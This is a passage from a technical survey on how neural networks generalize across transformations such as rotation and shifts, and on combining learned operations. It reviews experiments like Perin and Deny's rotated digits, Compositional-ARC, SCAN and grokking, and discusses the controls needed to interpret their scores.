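With *a* = 0.5 and *b* = 0.2, the withheld image is more similar to its own class, and the classifier labels it correctly. If the two values are swapped, the classifier gets it wrong. It also gets it wrong when the similarities are equal, because two images from class B outweigh one from class A.

Solving the regression directly confirms the formula. With *a* = 0.5 and *b* = 0.2, the weights that fit the three training images are about 1.34 for A₁ and −0.85 for each image from class B. The prediction for A₀ is therefore 1.34 × 0.5 − 2 × 0.85 × 0.2, or 0.33.

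In this calculation, the examples from class B, which were meant to show that orientation does not matter, move the prediction away from the right answer. A regression trained on A₁ alone would predict 0.5 for A₀, and adding the class B examples lowers this to 0.33. With *a* = 0.2 and *b* = 0.5, adding them changes the prediction from 0.2 to −1.51. The formula has no term that could use the rotation of one class to predict another, and any right answer it gives comes from local similarity.

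The same formula explains why more angles helped. With more angles, neighboring copies of a digit are more alike, and the kernel's eigenvalues for many of the patterns between the slowest and the fastest approach zero. This raises the mean inverse eigenvalue, which lowers *r*. Moving the two classes further apart also lowers *r*, by raising λ*ɴ*.

Rotation is hard for this kind of learner because a rotated image's pixels can differ greatly from the original's. Perin and Deny give the example of an upside-down 4, which might look more like a 6 than like an upright 4.

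### How well the theory fits real networks

The table for a pair of real digits is not exactly circulant, because the copies of a 4 are not evenly spaced between the copies of a 7. Perin and Deny made the table circulant by averaging along its diagonals, which they say they could not justify in advance. For pairs of digits, the formula's error still closely followed the error from exact kernel regression.

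The formula also roughly matched the errors of normally trained networks of ordinary width. In a test with all ten digits and 13 handwritten examples of each, the predicted accuracy rose with the number of angles much as a trained network's did. The match was looser for data sets with several examples per class, where the predicted error sizes were inaccurate but still indicated which data sets would be harder.

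On digits shifted sideways, a convolutional network whose last layer had separate weights for each position did not generalize well, while one with global average pooling made no errors. The pooling network's kernel treats all shifted copies of a digit as identical, even though their pixels differ, so its invariance is built in. Its errors were also remarkably low on rotated digits, although nothing in its design makes it invariant to rotation. The formula fitted it less well there. Perin and Deny speculate that the network finds small details that a digit keeps as it turns.

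The theory's largest assumption is that the kernel never changes. Perin and Deny acknowledge that, in practice, a network's kernel changes rapidly during the first few passes through the data, usually in a way that suits the task. They also say that networks which learn new features might learn symmetries in at least some cases. Their conclusion that conventional networks have no mechanism for learning a symmetry that is not built in therefore goes further than their proof. *Transversal Pooling Neural Networks* (2026) nevertheless cites their finding as a difficulty for learning symmetry from data.

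Letting the kernel change does not always help. *Breaking Data Symmetry is Needed For Generalization in Feature Learning Kernels* (2026) examines a method that adapts its measure of similarity to the data, using tasks such as addition modulo 61. The researchers split the data using a reflection that paired up all the training examples and left every test example unchanged. Test accuracy was close to zero because of the training set's symmetry, not its size. For one version of the method, removing a single training example raised accuracy to 98%, while removing whole pairs never helped.

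Results from other tasks are more encouraging. *Intrinsic Task Symmetry Drives Generalization in Algorithmic Tasks* (2026) measured how far models departed from a task's symmetry in 20 training runs per task. Runs that fell below a certain threshold on this measure reliably reached perfect test accuracy, and the others did not. Training can therefore produce a symmetry in some settings, although symmetry and accuracy are only correlated here.

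### From large classes to small ones

Perin and Deny withheld a single pose completely. The gaps in most real datasets are less regular, because a few classes have many examples and most have only a few. Zhou, Tajwar and colleagues (2022) asked in *Do Deep Networks Transfer Invariances Across Classes?* whether a network that learns to ignore a transformation on large classes also ignores it on small ones.

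They used Kuzushiji-49, a collection of handwritten Japanese characters in 49 classes, and removed examples until the largest class had 4,828 and the smallest had five. They made three versions of this training set. In one they rotated each image by a random angle, in another they varied the brightness of the background, and in the third they thickened or thinned the strokes. Each image received only one change, so a class with five images showed at most five rotations. So that the results would not depend on which characters were common, they repeated the process with 30 different orderings of the classes.

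They measured invariance by how much a change to the image altered the classifier's probabilities. If *p* is the list of probabilities for the original image and *q* the list for the changed one, the measure is the average over many images of

Σ*ⱼ* *pⱼ* ln(*pⱼ* / *qⱼ*)

where *j* runs over the classes. It is zero for a fully invariant classifier. If rotating an image changes the probabilities of two options from 90% and 10% to 50% each, it is about 0.37.

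For all three changes, the networks were less invariant on smaller classes. Showing the small classes more often during training helped somewhat but did not remove the pattern because, as Zhou and colleagues point out, repeating five images adds no new rotations. They also gave every class the same number of original characters and varied only how many changed copies each one had. The pattern remained, so it came mostly from the variety of changes the network saw in each class.

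Zhou and colleagues then trained a second model to generate the changes. It received an image without its class and learned to produce versions with, for example, a different background. Training the classifier on these more varied images made its invariance more even across classes. Average accuracy across the classes rose from 42.2% to 50.0% for background brightness and from 39.5% to 49.2% for stroke thickness. *Learning to Transform for Generalizable Instance-wise Invariance* (2023) reports a similar benefit for classes with few photographs from another model that learns transformations without relying on the class.

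The generating model in this remedy learned from the same training set as the classifier. The large classes therefore contained enough information about the change for a model to apply it to small classes, but ordinary training did not make the classifier use it that way. A gap in the data cannot be the whole explanation. This evidence does not extend to rotation, which Zhou and colleagues did not try because they knew of no successful attempt to teach it to this kind of generating model. The remedy also did not improve results on iNaturalist, a much larger collection of photographs covering 8,142 species.

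### When every example appears in every orientation

The results are quite different with *full augmentation*, which adds every transformed version of every training example to the training data, with the appropriate answer. Gerken and Kessel (2024), in *Emergent Equivariance in Deep Ensembles*, studied its effect on *ensembles*, which average the outputs of several networks trained from different random starts. They proved that, for infinitely wide networks, the average over all random starts is exactly equivariant at every stage of training and for every input, including inputs unlike any in the training data.

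The reason is easiest to see in the invariant case, for a fully connected network. The average prediction for a rotated input *gx* is a sum of terms *wᵢk*(*gx*, *xᵢ*). Rotating both inputs by the same amount does not change their similarity, so

*k*(*gx*, *xᵢ*) = *k*(*x*, *g*⁻¹*xᵢ*)

where *g*⁻¹ undoes the rotation. The training set contains every orientation, so *g*⁻¹*xᵢ* is also a training example. It has the same label as *xᵢ* and, by symmetry, the same weight. The sum for *gx* therefore contains the same terms as the sum for *x*, in a different order.

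Brugiapaglia and colleagues' proof about two-letter words has the same form. In both cases, a transformation leaves the training set and the training process unchanged, so it cannot affect the average prediction. This guaranteed a failure when swapping Y and Z changed the right answer, but it guarantees invariance here because rotating a digit normally leaves the right answer the same. Withholding the upright 5s removes the guarantee, because rotating the training set would then change it by moving the gap to a different angle. *Ensembles provably learn equivariance through data augmentation* (2024) proves that the result for ensembles does not depend on infinite width.

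The guarantee covers only the networks' average prediction. Gerken and Kessel trained networks to predict the energy of a small grid of magnetic spins, which stays the same when the grid makes a quarter turn. They then tested the networks on random inputs far from the training data. The average prediction of a large ensemble of wide networks departed from invariance by about 0.8%, compared with 82% for individual networks.

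In another experiment, convolutional networks trained on pictures of clothing at 16 angles were tested on handwritten digits. An ensemble of 100 networks gave the same label to an average of 15.24 of the 16 versions of each digit, compared with 12.77 for single networks. Invariance to rotation carried over to a new kind of image, but only in a limited sense. The networks had no labels for digits, so a consistent answer meant giving a 4, for example, the same clothing label at every angle.

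In *On genuine invariance learning without weight-tying*, Moskalev, Sepliarskaia and colleagues (2023) trained small fully connected networks on digits in four orientations, leaving out the 9s to avoid confusion with 6s. They compared augmentation alone, a design with built-in invariance, and augmentation plus a penalty when rotating the input changes the output.

| Method | Accuracy on rotated digits | Change in raw outputs under rotation (0 is invariant) | Similarity of the image regions used at different angles (1 is identical) |
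|---|---|---|---|
| Built-in invariance | 94.6% | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Augmentation alone | 94.0% | 98.6 | 0.17 |
| Augmentation with penalty | 87.9% | 0.02 | 0.95 |

The first two methods are almost equally accurate, but the networks trained with augmentation alone relied on different parts of a digit at different angles. Moskalev and colleagues conclude that these networks learned a separate set of features for each orientation. A high score on rotated digits therefore did not show that the network had one procedure for all of them, which supports the skeptics' argument about scores.

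Moskalev and colleagues gradually blended the digits with pictures of clothing. The invariance learned from augmentation alone deteriorated quickly, even with a slight blend, while the invariance from the other two methods persisted. But the penalty also made the networks less sensitive to changes of every kind, including useful ones, which probably explains their lower accuracy.

These findings are compatible with Gerken and Kessel's, since the errors of individual networks can cancel out in an average. The severity of the failure also depends on the measure, because raw outputs can change a great deal without changing the label. Gerken and Kessel's single networks still gave the same label to about 80% of the rotated digits. Their guarantee is about averages, so it gives little reason to expect that a single frozen model will pass the test.

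### Why some transformations did carry over

Two earlier results seem to conflict with Perin and Deny's. Biscione and Bowers's network recognized digits across the canvas after learning them only at the left edge. Cooper and colleagues' networks recognized airplanes after large in-plane rotations, even though they had seen those airplanes in only a limited range of orientations during training. Differences between the experiments suggest several possible explanations, all conjectural.

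One difference is that Biscione and Bowers's network learned to ignore position from letters before it was trained on any digits, whereas Perin and Deny trained on all the classes together. In terms of the four-point example, training on letters first may have raised *a*, the similarity between two views of the same thing. In Perin and Deny's training, upright copies of the other digits could count against the withheld digit throughout. Biscione and Bowers's network failed in a similar way when they trained it on all the letters together and kept Z in one corner.

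This explanation requires the kernel to change during the first stage, which can happen in real networks but not in Perin and Deny's theory. A direct test would train a network on nine digits in every orientation, then on the tenth without its upright pose, and compare it with a network trained on all of this data at once.

Shifts may also be easier than rotations for a convolutional network because its filters already slide across the image. Training may only need to make the last layers ignore position, while rotation may also require filters that detect the same feature at different angles. But Perin and Deny's results on shifted digits show that sliding filters are not enough by themselves. *Latent Equivariant Operators for Robust Object Recognition* also shows how much design can matter. At the largest vertical shifts, the ordinary classifier scored below 20%, while a model with a built-in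 operation for shifting its internal representation scored about 96%, though it was also given the size of each shift.

Neither explanation accounts for the airplane results, because Cooper and colleagues trained on the fully shown and restricted airplanes together and used flat rotations, as Perin and Deny did. Variety is a more plausible explanation. Perin and Deny's networks saw nine complete classes, whereas Cooper and colleagues used up to 40 fully shown airplanes and found that accuracy rose with the number. Airplanes also share more features than digits do.

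Variety might also help explain Zhou and colleagues' results. Their training data had 49 classes, but the largest supplied 61% of the images, so only a few characters appeared in a wide range of orientations. The clot-removal simulations in *An Exploratory Study into using Machine-Learning for Fast Step-by-step Emulation* also fit this idea. The model Erwin already performed well when random rotations had turned some blood vessels toward each direction but had not turned every vessel toward all of them. To test the idea on digits or characters, researchers could keep the angles and the total number of images fixed and vary only how many classes appear in every orientation.

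## What combined transformations add

The tests in the previous section changed each example in only one way. A model can pass all of them and still fail when two changes are combined, because it may have stored each transformation separately and be unable to apply one to the result of another. Tests on combinations can reveal this failure. In most of the experiments below, the model has to carry out the transformations itself.

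The order of the transformations can matter. Two shifts give the same result in either order, but a rotation and a shift usually don't. For example, suppose a dot is two cells to the right of a grid's center. A quarter turn counterclockwise about the center moves it to two cells above the center, and a shift of three cells to the right then leaves it three cells right and two above. If the shift comes first, the dot moves to five cells right of the center, and the turn takes it to five cells above. A model that ignores the order must get at least one of these cases wrong, so testing both orders can reveal an error that testing two shifts can't.

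### The score to expect

A low score on a combination means little if the model already fails at one of the parts, so the tester should first measure each part alone. Suppose a model gets 90% of shifts and 80% of rotations right. If the errors are independent, it should get

0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72

or 72% of the combined cases right. Only a score clearly below that points to a failure of combination.

The expected score of 72% assumes that the two kinds of error are independent. If every example the model gets wrong when shifted is also one it gets wrong when rotated, the expected score is 80%. If the two kinds of error never fall on the same example, it is 70%. A score of 65% would be weak evidence of a problem with 100 test examples, where a true rate of 72% has a standard error of about 4.5 percentage points, but strong evidence with 1,000, where the standard error is about 1.4 points.

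Taoudi-Benchekroun and colleagues trained small networks on single grid operations and some pairs, then tested them on new pairs of the same operations. Their best network, a transformer that applies the same layers repeatedly, got 81.0% of new grids right when it had trained on the sequence of operations, but only 0.1% when the pair was new. The 81.0% covers single operations and pairs together. If it were the score for single operations alone, independent errors would predict about 66% on pairs. The 0.1% is so far below this that the exact baseline hardly matters. One common error was to carry out an operation from training in place of the one requested.

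### Two steps on four letters

Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, trained small language models from scratch to transform strings of letters. (This is not the team that rotated digits.) The operation F1 moves each letter 13 places through the alphabet, starting again from A after Z. F2 moves the first letter of the string to the end. Applying F1 and then F2 to APPL gives

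APPL → NCCY → CCYN

The model has to write the middle string before the answer, which lets the researchers see which step went wrong. This is a simple form of *chain of thought*, in which a language model writes out intermediate steps. The researchers compared four conditions and counted a response as correct only if the middle string and the answer were both right.

| Condition | Example of training | Example of test | Fully correct |
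|---|---|---|---|
| In distribution | F1 then F2 | F1 then F2 | 100% |
| Compositional | F1 then F2; F2 then F1; F2 twice | F1 twice | 0.01% |
| Partly new | F1 twice | F1 then F2 | 0% |
| Wholly new | F2 twice | F1 twice | 0% |

The compositional condition matters most here because the models had practiced both operations. When asked to apply F1 twice, they always wrote the correct intermediate string but almost always gave the wrong final answer. They seemed to follow the most similar sequence from training, F1 then F2. Given APPL, for example, they would correctly write NCCY and then answer CCYN, although applying F1 again would have restored APPL.

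Even the 0.01% looks like luck, because F1 and F2 have the same effect on 26 of the 456,976 possible four-letter strings. For example, both turn ANAN into NANA. These strings make up 0.006% of the total, which rounds to 0.01%.

The design used by Zhao and colleagues is too limited to support their conclusion that the models replicate patterns from training and cannot generalize to new combinations. In the compositional training data, whenever F1 came first, F2 came second. A model could fit the data perfectly while ignoring the second instruction if the first was F1. The data therefore supported a competing rule, as they did when Biscione and Bowers kept some letters in one quarter of the canvas. With only two operations there are four ordered pairs, and withholding any one of them leaves such a shortcut. Training on more operations would make these shortcuts less useful.

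The models that trained only on two-step problems also failed on single steps. When asked to apply F1 once to AABD, one model wrote a string of eight letters and then answered AABD, which is the result of applying F1 twice. It had apparently learned the two-step sequence as a unit, so its failure on new pairs is not only a failure to combine steps.

The same experiments show why testers need to be careful about order. F1 and F2 happen to give the same result in either order, since APPL also becomes CCYN by way of PPLA. Models trained on one order and tested on the other carried out the steps in the order they had learned, so they got every middle string wrong but would have scored 100% on a test that checked only answers.

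To remove this coincidence, the researchers added F3, which reverses the string. F2 then F3 turns APPL into ALPP, while F3 then F2 turns it into PPAL. Models trained on either order scored 0% on the other, for both the middle strings and the answers.

The paper also has a formula that extends the independence baseline. In simplified notation, the probability of a correct response is

*P* = *P*₀ × *a*ᵐ × *b*ⁿ × *c*

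where *P*₀ is the success rate on familiar problems, *m* is the number of letters in unfamiliar positions and *n* is the number of unfamiliar operations. The factors *a*, *b* and *c* lie between 0 and 1, and *c* applies only if the combination is new. If *c* is 1, combining costs nothing. In the compositional condition *P*₀ is 1 and only the combination is new, so *c* is about 0.0001. The researchers derive a threshold of novelty beyond which success must fall exponentially. But the threshold equals ln *P*₀ divided by a positive number, so it can never be above zero, and the formula really predicts a decline from the first unfamiliar element.

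### Do the letter results apply to large models?

In the blog post *Is chain-of-thought AI reasoning a mirage?*, Goedecke argues that they do not. One objection is that a model with about 600,000 weights may be too small to break a sequence into its parts. Another is that the task is computation, not reasoning. Reasoning models work in ordinary language and often change direction, with phrases like "wait, what if we tried", whereas the letter task has one fixed procedure that leaves no room to do so. Goedecke adds that the paper does not compare the models with people, who also rely on templates and do badly outside their own fields.

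The current version of the paper partly answers the objection about size. Zhao and colleagues trained models with up to 3 billion weights from scratch and found the same pattern. They also fine-tuned two existing language models, LLaMA3-8B and Qwen3-14B-Instruct, with 8 and 14 billion weights. Both scored 100% on familiar combinations. On new combinations of familiar operations, LLaMA3-8B scored 8.52% and Qwen3-14B-Instruct scored 0.01%.

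These results are still weak evidence of what a large model can do without fine-tuning. The fine-tuning took 24,000 steps of 128 examples each, about 3 million examples in one narrow format, and may have created the rigid habit seen in the test. A fairer test would be to explain F1 and F2 in plain English to a model without this fine-tuning and ask it to apply F1 twice. If it succeeded, the fine-tuning would be the likely cause of the earlier failure.

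The researchers acknowledge that their letter task may not capture the richness of natural language, so that objection remains open. Whether the task counts as reasoning matters less here, because a test for rule learning should measure whether a model can follow a fixed procedure. The lack of a comparison with people weakens the case for the word "mirage" in the title but doesn't affect the scores.

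When the researchers fine-tuned their small models on data that included the missing transformation, the models learned it quickly, even though it made up only about 0.015% of the data. This fits the view that the failures reveal gaps in the training data, although the researchers regard the fine-tuning as a patch that only widens the range of familiar cases.

### Repeating one small step

The simplest way to combine transformations is to repeat the same one. In *Learning Canonical Transformations*, Dulberg and Cohen (2020) trained some convolutional networks to redraw a random polygon two pixels to the right, and others to redraw it turned 7.2 degrees clockwise. At test time they fed each output back in as the next input, up to 50 times. For the rotation networks, 50 steps make exactly one full turn.

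Dulberg and Cohen varied the number of different shapes in training from 100 to unlimited. They also varied the number of repetitions. Some networks trained on single steps only, while others trained on a random number of steps, up to a maximum set between two and nine, with the error measured at the end of the sequence.

A network trained only on single shifts of an unlimited supply of shapes could shift new shapes 50 times almost perfectly, even when they were much larger, hollow, and on a grid eight times as wide. Adding repeated shifts to the training made results slightly worse when the supply of shapes was unlimited, but it helped when there were fewer shapes. After 50 steps, a network trained on 500 shapes with up to nine repetitions had an accuracy of 0.90, compared with 0.84 for one trained on 10,000 shapes with single steps.

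For rotation, networks needed both variety and repetition in their training data. The best network had trained on unlimited shapes with up to nine repetitions and could continue far beyond nine, but only on shapes and grids like those in training. Dulberg and Cohen suggest that convolution suits shifts better than rotations.

Networks trained with more repetitions were slightly worse at the first step but better by the fiftieth. They seem to have learned to produce outputs that they could keep transforming, not just to make each step more precise.

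This test is easier than the letter task in one respect, because the researchers' program repeated the step and the network never had to track the sequence or choose the next operation. Success shows that the learned step still works when applied to its own output, but not that the network could combine two different steps when instructed to.

### Three changes to one object

Mondorf and colleagues built a harder test, in which the model has to work out the transformations from examples before combining them. Each *Compositional-ARC* problem uses grids of 10 by 10 cells, with one or two colored objects. There are five basic transformations:

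- moving an object one cell right or down
- rotating it a quarter turn
- reflecting it
- extending it by one cell to the left or upward
- changing its color to red or orange

An object's shape, its color and the presence of a particular neighboring object are each a cue for one transformation. In one problem, L-shaped objects might move down and green objects might be reflected, so a green L is both moved and reflected. If the neighbor is also present, a third transformation applies. The cues are paired with different transformations from one problem to the next, so a model cannot memorize that green means reflection.

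Five transformations can form ten different sets of three. The researchers withheld two of these sets from training and used them for the test. They compared two conditions:

- **3-Shot:** the model sees three examples of the full three-way combination, then applies it to a new grid.
- **Systematicity:** the model sees six examples of single transformations and six of pairs, then has to apply all three together for the first time in that problem.

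The researchers' own model is a transformer with only 5.7 million weights, trained separately for each condition on 82,908 problems. Its weights are frozen during the test, but each test problem includes its own study examples in the input. These examples supply the particular transformations, so the weights only have to hold a method for using the examples, whereas in the earlier shift and rotation tests the weights had to hold everything.

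| Model | 3-Shot | Systematicity | Systematicity after further training on the test's study examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 22.28% | 0.99% | Not tested |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 30.08% | 2.66% | Not tested |
| o3-mini, low reasoning effort | 64.04% | 0.53% | Not tested |
| Llama-3.2-3B-ReARC | 85.85% | 0.87% | 73.70% |
| Mistral-NeMO-Minitron-8B-Full | 95.71% | 0.70% | 78.20% |
| The 5.7-million-weight model | 99.92% | 78.26% | Not tested |

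The Llama and Mistral models had been adapted to grid puzzles in advance. For the scores in the last column, their weights also changed during the test.

The 3-Shot condition is a useful control because o3-mini could often carry out a three-way transformation after seeing examples of the full transformation. Its 0.53% under Systematicity was therefore not just due to difficulty with grids. But the researchers don't report how often each language model could apply a single transformation from the study examples, which the independence baseline requires. A model that applied each transformation correctly only 17% of the time would be expected to get all three right about 0.5% of the time. The errors suggest that o3-mini could do at least some of the parts, since about 31% of its wrong answers applied one transformation correctly and left out the others.

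The prompt also restricted the language models to returning only the final grid, without explanation, and o3-mini ran at its lowest reasoning effort to save money. All these models date from 2024 or early 2025, so their scores are now mainly of historical interest.

### Newer language models

More recent models do better, but in the available results they still score lower on unseen combinations. Taoudi-Benchekroun and colleagues gave several language models a prompt with five worked examples and a new grid. When the examples included the pair of operations being tested, Google's Gemini 3 Pro solved 39 of 50 problems. It solved 14 with an unseen pair and 24 with a longer unseen sequence. OpenAI's o3 solved 19, 4 and 6 in the same three conditions. These prompts named the operations in plain words.

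If combining transformations were the main difficulty, Gemini would probably have scored worse on the longer sequences, but it scored better. The particular operations may matter as much as their number, and the scores are imprecise because each condition had only 50 problems. The researchers didn't test single operations separately, so these scores cannot be compared with the independence baseline.

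*Grid-Bench* (2026) tested six language models on increasingly long sequences of changes to grids with two, three or four dimensions. Accuracy fell sharply as the sequences grew, and models that were about equally good at single changes differed widely on longer sequences. Small differences in single-step accuracy could explain this gap, even if the models are equally good at combining steps. If errors are independent, a model that gets 99% of single steps right would get a 50-step sequence right 61% of the time, compared with 22% for a model that gets 97% of single steps right.

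Scores on the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), the grid puzzles that inspired *Compositional-ARC*, are rising fast. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey from March, reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro solved 90.5% of the first version but 54.2% of the second, and attributes the drop to the difficulty of combining rules. By June, *Language-Guided Abstraction for Visual Reasoning* (2026) cited top scores of 93.0% on the first version and 68.8% on the second. The two versions contain different puzzles, so the drop can't be attributed to combining rules alone.

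Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab (2026), in *Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers*, say language models are still unreliable at solving new problems by combining familiar skills. Their remedy is a *harness*, a program that controls what text the model receives on each run. The model writes code to split a long task into short pieces, and the harness starts a new run of the model on each piece, so every input looks familiar even when the whole task does not.

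They trained a model with 30 billion weights on short tasks only and tested it on tasks 2 to 64 times as long. With the harness, its scores on the long tasks closely followed its scores on the short ones. Without the harness, the model improved on short tasks during training but much less on long ones. As in Dulberg and Cohen's experiment, a program outside the network did part of the combining, but here the model had to learn how to divide up the work.

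### What training on many tasks teaches

The 5.7-million-weight model averaged 86.73% on *Compositional-ARC* across four different choices of test sets, so its success did not depend on a lucky choice. But all its training problems had the same form as the test problems. In each one, the model saw single changes and pairs of changes, then had to apply three at once. It may have learned to solve this family of problems without gaining a general ability to combine whatever it knows.

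Mondorf and colleagues argue that the changing tasks were essential. For comparison, they trained a similar model on problems in which each cue always meant the same thing. It got over 99% of its training examples right and 0% of the new three-way combinations. But this model had 1,260 training examples and only 20 test examples, whereas the main model had more than 80,000 problems with several examples in each, so the amount of data could also explain the difference.

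Removing parts of the study examples gives better evidence about what the model relied on. Average accuracy fell from 86.73% to 75.27% without the single transformations and to 21.01% without the pairs. The researchers suggest that going straight from one change to three is harder than going through pairs. The order of the changes may be another reason. If an object grows to the left and then turns clockwise, the new cells end up on top, but if it turns first, they end up on the left. Examples of pairs can show which order applies, which isn't possible with single changes.

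The withheld combinations also shared parts with those used in training. For example, training left out the combination of moving, rotating and extending, but it included each pair of these changes alongside some other change.

A high score on the withheld sets is therefore good evidence that the model learned something close to a rule for this family of problems, rather than just memorizing the other eight. The score doesn't show that the model's parts are separate and reusable, a distinction Dimitriadis and Samothrakis drew for their own grid network. It also doesn't show that the model could combine four changes, or two it had never seen together.

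A stricter test could check the last point. Three of the ten sets contain both rotating and extending. If the researchers removed all three from training, the model would not see both changes applied to the same object until the test. They could then give it only single examples, state the order, and compare its score on the pair with the product of its scores on rotating and extending alone.

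## Overfitting, small training sets and side effects of the transformation

A model can score low on transformed data for many reasons besides having learned a local pattern. It may have trained on too few examples, stopped training too early or started with unlucky initial weights. The transformation may also have damaged the examples or changed their right answers. Each cause can be detected with a control, and the easiest control is to compare three scores instead of two.

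### Three scores

The third score is accuracy on the training examples themselves.

| Training examples | Original test set | Transformed test set | Possible explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Low | The model did not learn the task |
| High | Low | Low | Overfitting; the transformed score is uninformative |
| High | High | Low | A local pattern, or a faulty transformation |
| High | High | High | A rule, built-in invariance or wide training coverage |

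A small drop from a low score is easy to misread. Suppose each question has two possible answers, and a model scores 99% on its training examples, 60% on the original test set and 55% on the transformed one. It lost only five points, but it started only ten points above chance. Looking only at the examples it got right before the transformation doesn't solve the problem. A model that knows 20% of the answers and guesses the rest will score 60%, and two thirds of its right answers will be lucky. If a harmless transformation makes it guess again, it will lose half of those lucky answers, so its accuracy on this subset will fall from 100% to 67%.

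To control for overfitting, the tester plots a *learning curve*, which shows accuracy on the original test set for copies of the model trained on a quarter, half and all of the data. If accuracy is still rising when the model is trained on all of the data, more data of the same kind may help, and the tester can postpone the transformed test.

If a model gets high scores on all three tests, we also need to check how it was trained. *ARC Is a Vision Problem!* (2025) describes a system for solving ARC grid puzzles. For each new puzzle, the system flips, rotates, shifts and rescales the examples, then trains on all these copies before it answers. It could pass a rotation test because it was trained on rotated copies.

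### Learning from a handful of examples

An ARC puzzle usually comes with two to four example pairs, each showing a grid before and after some change. Xu and Miikkulainen (2025), in *Neural Cellular Automata for ARC-AGI*, trained a new network for each puzzle, using only that puzzle's examples. They used a *neural cellular automaton*, a grid of cells in which one small network repeatedly updates every cell from its own state and those of its neighbors. The input grid is the starting state, and the colors after ten updates are the answer.

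Of 400 puzzles, they excluded 138 because the grid changes size and 90 because the test grids contain colors that the examples lack. Each color had its own input and output, so those 90 puzzles resemble Marcus's odd numbers. The networks solved 23 of the remaining 172 puzzles, or 13%.

On 95 of the 172 puzzles, the network's error on the training examples fell almost to zero, but more than 80 of these networks still failed the test. About half of the 23 solved puzzles were in this group, a success rate of about 12%, compared with 15% for the other 77 puzzles, so a close fit to the examples did not predict a right answer. Xu and Miikkulainen attribute these failures to overfitting, but add that it is often unclear whether their design could have represented the right solution.

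Two puzzles were in effect tests on transformed data. In one, the network was trained on a few small grids to draw a spiral and could then draw one on a grid of 100 by 100 cells. Part of this success comes from the design, because every cell uses the same network whatever the size of the grid.

In the other puzzle, the network has to fill in the missing corner of 2-by-2 squares. Any of the four corners can be missing, but the examples show only three of these cases. A plain automaton failed on the fourth. It succeeded when the researchers updated a random selection of cells at each step of training, which they think eliminates fragile solutions. The examples were the same both times, so they cannot fully explain the first failure.

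In *ARC-NCA*, Guichard, Reimers and colleagues (2025) tried five similar designs on 262 other ARC puzzles. Each design solved between 6.5% and 12.9% of them, while four of the designs together solved 17.6%. The designs may have different strengths, but the researchers ran each only once per puzzle, so some of the differences between them may be luck.

With more training data, automata of this kind can do much better. In *Reasoning with Neural Cellular Automata*, Etcheverry, Miotti and colleagues (2026) trained one with about 10,000 weights to solve mazes. It solved every test maze, from 13 by 13 cells to 201 by 201, with no change to its weights, although the number of steps rose from 300 for the smallest to 13,000 for the largest. Another of their automata solved 48.8% of ARC puzzles when allowed two attempts at each. It had also trained on many other examples and on mirrored, recolored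 and shifted copies, so its score doesn't show what a network can learn from a single puzzle.

### Separating size from variety

A model that fails after training on a small dataset may have seen too few examples or too little variety, and many experiments change both at once. *Curiosity-Driven Development of Action and Language in Robots Through Self-Exploration* (2025) reports that a robot's success at commands it had not practiced fell from 85.1% to 29% as its vocabulary shrank. The robot always trained on a third of the possible commands, so it practiced about 60 of 180 with the largest vocabulary and 16 of 48 with the smallest. Either the smaller number of practiced commands or the smaller vocabulary could explain the drop.

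In *Revisiting the Compositional Generalization Abilities of Neural Sequence Models*, Patel, Bhattamishra and colleagues (2022) used SCAN, a set of 20,910 simple commands introduced in *Generalization without systematicity* (2017). A network has to translate each command into actions, so "walk twice" becomes WALK WALK. In the hardest version they used, the training data contains "jump" only once, by itself, along with about 13,200 examples built from three other verbs. The test consists of 7,706 longer commands with "jump", such as "jump twice". In earlier work, standard networks scored close to zero on this test.

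Patel and colleagues added more verbs, such as "swim" and "clap", that follow the same grammar. They removed old examples to keep the training set from growing. They did not change the test, and they still showed the model "jump" only once. Accuracy rose with the number of verbs until it was almost perfect. With enough verbs, a transformer did well after training on 2,000 examples, less than a fifth of the original number.

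Adding verbs did not help if most of them appeared only once or twice. In one uneven training set, 10% of the verbs appeared in 500 longer commands each, 30% in ten and the rest in one. Networks trained on it struggled, so each new verb needs to appear in several different commands.

Larger networks also tended to do worse on "jump" (the table's third row) when there were few verbs, even though networks of every size were nearly perfect on a random split. With more verbs, the larger networks were less prone to this failure.

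These results support the view that failures reveal gaps in the training data. They also partly answer the objection that covering more cases in training is not the same as learning a rule, because the networks never saw "jump" in a longer command during training. The number of verbs may matter for the same reason that the number of fully shown airplanes did in Cooper and colleagues' experiments. In SCAN, the network's internal code for "jump" moved closer to the codes for other verbs as the number of those verbs grew, which would lead the network to treat "jump" like them.

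There is less agreement about scale. *-CFQ* (2020) found that new combinations remained difficult at every training set size, although more data continued to help. Redhardt and colleagues (2025) suggested that larger models would also combine familiar parts better. Taoudi-Benchekroun and colleagues tested this on their grid tasks with models of 1, 5 and 25 million weights, each trained on 100,000 examples, and found no significant improvement. All three models are tiny by current standards, so this is weak evidence against the suggestion.

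### Stopping too early

A network can also fail because training ended too soon. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, trained small transformers to fill in missing entries in tables of operations such as division modulo 97. In one run, the network trained on half of the table. It was almost perfect on that half within 1,000 steps, but took nearly a million to become as accurate on the other half. It made very little visible progress on the other half before step 100,000, so anyone who stopped there would have concluded that it had overfit and would not improve.

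Networks take longer to generalize when the training set is smaller. On a task about combining permutations, with 25% to 30% of the table in training, removing one percentage point of the data increased the typical time by 40% to 50%. Removing five points would therefore make it five to eight times as long. *Weight decay*, which pulls the weights toward zero during training, more than halved the data needed. On one operation, *x*³ + *xy*² + *y* modulo 97, the network never generalized within the time allowed, even when it trained on 95% of the table.

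Delayed generalization also occurs outside arithmetic. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) produced it with images, language and molecules, and removed the delay from arithmetic tasks. The delay therefore depends partly on how researchers set up the training.

The control is to keep training long after the training score is perfect and to track the score on transformed data separately from the ordinary test score, because the two may not improve together. Long training did not help Perin and Deny's networks with the withheld digit, and Hu and colleagues' networks still had holes under settings known to produce grokking. Longer training can show that a network needed more time, but it can't rule out that a network that still fails would eventually succeed.

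### Luck in the training run

Two copies of a network can train on the same data and learn different things. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, trained 100 copies of BERT, an early language model from Google, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. All the copies started from the same pretrained model and differed only in the *seed*, a random number that determined the starting weights of a small final layer and the order of the training examples.

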